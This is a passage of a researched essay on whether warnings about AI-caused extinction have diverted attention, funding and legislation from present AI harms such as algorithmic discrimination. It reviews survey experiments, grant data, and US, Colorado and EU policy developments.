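Some people also count future generations when weighing the harm of extinction. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, defines longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. The DAIR authors criticised the Future of Life Institute for holding such views. But the case for concern does not depend on longtermism, since extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but now thinks it is a roundabout way to persuade people.

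### Does concern about one risk use up attention for the other?

Critics can make the diversion argument without calling extinction a fantasy. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but gives priority to more urgent harms, especially as researchers' resources shrink. The peer-reviewed *AI and the falling sky* contains a version about publicity, in which headlines about existential risk draw attention away from the fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits.

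Brauner and Chan answer that governments can deal with several risks at once. They point out that climate policy requires governments to face air pollution and today's natural disasters as well as prevent more extreme weather later. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks from AI seriously. These answers show that doing both is possible, which few critics would deny. The critics complain that politicians and editors in fact neglect present harms.

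Häggström explains the disagreement with a simple model of two neighbouring fields. If they share a fixed pool of attention, one field can gain only what the other loses. But news about one field may make people more interested in the whole subject, and if enough of that interest spills over, both gain. Which happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between resources. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, but money is more flexible. A donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention, in which case a grant for AI safety would take no money from fairness research.

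Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for Tegmark's institute, test a more elaborate version of the argument. In their reconstruction, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than extinction talk, since it could have produced both the investment and the alarm.

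They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but allow that some distraction could occur, particularly if companies talked only about future systems and played down current harms. Their reconstruction may make the argument too easy to attack. An editor who gives the front page to Hinton when it might have gone to Gebru has diverted attention, even if investment does not increase and no new law is passed.

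### Marketing and influence over regulation

People often combine the diversion argument with two accusations about who benefits. One is that extinction talk is marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Bender welcomed the pause letter's question about propaganda but dismissed its later questions as "unhinged AI hype" that helped companies sell AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*. The other accusation is that such talk helps companies shape regulation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Hanna and Bender similarly argue that corporate laboratories publish poor research that steers regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Nkonde makes neither accusation in her 2023 texts.

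Brauner and Chan reply that most people who signed the extinction statement were academics outside industry. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens politicians risks stricter rules. The comparison with tobacco is not very convincing, because a warning about cancer makes cigarettes less attractive, whereas a warning that AI may become enormously powerful could attract investors.

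These accusations are separate from the diversion argument. A company can exploit a true warning, and a sincere academic can draw attention away from present harms without meaning to. Proof that an executive had a selfish motive would be a good reason to distrust the executive's policy proposals, but it would be weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Which harms should policy put first?

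The choice would matter less if the same policies dealt with both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argue that they often would, because the harms share causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A health system, for example, used a program to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The program estimated need from past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Many extinction scenarios also start with a badly chosen objective. Another shared cause is competition, which pushes companies to release products before testing them properly.

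Brauner and Chan therefore recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more money for research on safety and social effects. The audits they propose resemble the impact assessments that Nkonde wants. Nkonde and the pause letter's signatories also both favour legal liability.

The overlap is only partial. An auditor of mortgage software compares its errors across racial groups, while an auditor of an advanced model may test whether it would break into a computer. These jobs need different skills, and a regulator with a small budget would have to choose whom to hire. Brauner and Chan also suggest that governments monitor large uses of computing power, but a fraud-profiling program like the Dutch one may need very little. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off too, since cleaning bias out of training data might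 do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Liability makes companies pay after harm has occurred, so it could not be enforced after an extinction, though it could still discourage the smaller failures that might come first.

Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that replacement by a more intelligent AI was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination," and added that bias was happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres left out the added remark when they quoted Hinton in 2024. The omission matters because Hinton considered bias urgent even though he ranked it as less serious. A government could agree with Hinton's ranking and still deal with wrongful arrests first, since it already knows how to reduce them.

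Buolamwini's emphasis on redress offers another reason to attend to present harms, one that holds however likely extinction is. She argues in the 2025 podcast that accountability has to include correcting the damage AI systems have already done. A police force that has jailed the wrong person owes that person a remedy, whatever other dangers the government has to consider.

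## Has concern about extinction crowded out action on present harms?

The diversion argument holds only if talk of extinction has caused governments to do less about biased software than they otherwise would have. Showing that they have done little is not enough. Nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, but signs of diversion might appear in public opinion, news coverage, grants and lawmaking. The best evidence is about public opinion, which is also the furthest of the four from what critics complain about.

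### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be, though only the June experiment included all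 three ratings. If extinction news distracts people, those who read it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

The extinction headlines mostly did not distract participants from immediate harms. Participants had absorbed the headlines, which raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the June increase could easily be due to chance. The June participants also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

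One result pointed the other way. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June they used a larger sample and asked each person about every kind of harm, rather than only one, as in May. This time the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero, so the May result was probably a fluke.

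The design limits what the experiments can show. Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they never had to choose between harms. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments also cannot show whether stories about extinction replace stories about bias.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. Survey respondents can also rate two problems highly without making the choice between them that a committee chair has to make.

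Extinction messages may not hold the public's attention at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what would rouse the public, not to measure whether talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Their main examples of nearer harms are lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, so the findings may not carry over to racial discrimination.

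### Searches, followers and grants

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the broadest review of other evidence. It covers policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. Many of the forum's readers worry about extinction, and Grunewald, who works in AI governance, acknowledges being closer to the safety side. The post was published on 21 December 2023, less than seven months after the extinction statement, which was too early to show any slow effects.

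Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate how searches for AI extinction affected searches for other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. When extinction searches rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by an estimated 0.2, but the margin of error included zero. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with a margin of error that excluded zero, although Grunewald names copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald concedes is unrealistic.

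Critics of extinction talk seem to have gained Twitter followers faster that spring, and at least three of them, including Bender and Narayanan, had a sudden jump around the time of the warnings or just after. Some of those new followers may have come because of the quarrel.

The grants matter more, because they pay for staff. Grunewald lists awards from two large American foundations, including some to Nkonde's own organisation:

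| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

Each 2023 grant was worth more per year than the one before it. Ford made its two grants in August 2023, after both warnings. Grunewald could not establish the month of the MacArthur grant, so it may have come before them. AI for the People also fared less well than the table suggests. Ford had given it $300,000 in 2021 but does not appear among its donors in the 2023 list, and the group's listed total therefore fell from $500,000 to $350,000. In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present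 harms, without saying over how many years.

These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. But foundations might have given even more that year without the concern about extinction, because ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general interest. The figures also don't cover later years, for which good data on philanthropy are hard to find. There seems to be no systematic count of news stories either, a serious gap because the critics' letter of May 2023 was largely a complaint about journalists.

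The comparison with environmentalism is less useful. People sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from habitat loss. Grunewald doubts that this shows much, because few environmentalists care only about present damage, whereas many people in AI ethics reject the extinction scenario. Perhaps someone should have accused climate campaigners of distracting the public from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

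### Congress before and after the warnings

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, the impact assessment bill that Nkonde championed, had already gone four years without passing when the extinction statement came out. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019 and again in 2022, when it failed to pass even though Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency. They reintroduced it in September 2023 and in 2025. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the latest Senate version on 25 June 2025 with seven other Democrats, and LegiScan shows no action since its referral to the Commerce Committee. The House version, which also has only Democratic sponsors, has got no further.

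Talk of extinction in 2023 cannot explain a failure in 2019 or 2022. The diversion argument is more plausible as a claim that the warnings used up the new interest in AI that ChatGPT had created in Congress, but Congress did not focus that interest on extinction. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. If anything took priority over discrimination, it was the wish to stay ahead in AI. The roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and innovation, but left it to committees to consider legislation on both bias and long-term risk.

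President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is even harder to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Biden signed it five months after the extinction statement, and it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Grunewald quotes Buolamwini calling it "quite comprehensive." President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both safety tests and discrimination.

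### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Warnings about extinction evidently did not stop Colorado from passing the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement. The law would have made companies that used AI in important decisions about jobs, housing or health care take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments, much as Nkonde had urged Congress to require.

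Colorado's AI law never took effect. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn it on grounds of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The next month the legislature replaced the law, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

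The new act applies from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a landlord who uses software to screen tenants must tell applicants. If the software contributes to a rejection, the landlord must explain its role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. Applicants can still sue under older discrimination law, but the new act drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, so landlords no longer have to look for bias beforehand.

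Those who weakened the law gave reasons unrelated to extinction. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored both versions, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he might have been ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Business groups continue to lobby over what remains of the law. The US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before they become binding (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Still, in late November Zweifel-Keegan told companies to prepare for January, when California's rules on automated decisions also take effect (*A view from DC*, 2026).

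Musk's role is awkward for both sides of the dispute. He had signed the pause letter, and critics suspected signatories like him of using distant dangers to avoid regulation in the present. His company did try to avoid such regulation, but it did so by challenging the discrimination rules directly in court.

### The European Union's delay

The timing in Europe fits the diversion argument better, because legislators delayed the rules most relevant to discrimination but not those for the most powerful models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. That chapter, which includes rules on the gravest risks from the most capable models, has applied since August 2025. The rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover software for hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026. In mid-2026,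 legislators amended the act to postpone them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Another explanation is that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, European standards bodies were supposed to set them for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the law, so without one it is less sure what to do.

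Politics also played a part. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the changes were presented in terms of "simplification" and European competitiveness. Raposo thinks the act overregulates and considers the amendments mostly cosmetic. The EU has still acted on some present harms. Its bans on practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it, have applied since February 2025.

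### The campaign to override state laws

In the United States, the most determined opponents of rules on present harms have usually opposed rules on advanced AI too. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) records that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Congress then refused to put a similar one in the annual defence bill, despite what Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) describes as intense pressure from the White House and the technology industry.

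Trump responded that December with an executive order favouring a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In July 2026 the administration went further with a proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), although Colorado had already repealed the ban.

Such a campaign threatens state laws of both kinds and has put some unlikely allies on the same side. The privacy group EPIC opposed the ten-year ban, as did 40 state attorneys general. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has pressed for guardrails on AI, opposed the executive order. Its head called the override "politically toxic" in Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025).

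Industry lobbying, party division and the fear of falling behind rivals are enough to explain most of these setbacks. Extinction talk may also have contributed, since a bill can fail for several reasons at once. But anyone who blames it for a particular failure should be able to name a legislator or official who dropped work on discrimination because of it, and the public record contains little evidence of this.

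### Agendas can shift without public opinion

Critics can accept all the survey results and still argue that present harms lost attention, because many of them were not making a claim about the public. Hanna and Bender, for instance, worried about the effect on regulators. In Scientific American they cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. Buolamwini said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

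*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, similarly argues that the Zurich experiments count against a simple theory that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. But it says the experiments leave open how such talk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

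The clearest case of possible crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Grunewald accepts this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. That is reasonable for an international meeting if governments really were dealing with those problems elsewhere.

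A more consequential case of diversion may be taking shape in Washington. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and the government a power to block dangerous models. The same draft would override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, states could lose their rules on automated hiring or lending in exchange for federal control over advanced AI. A survey of public concern would not detect this kind of diversion, because it would result from a political bargain.

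Concern about extinction did not start the push to override state laws, however. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended those laws for three years, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
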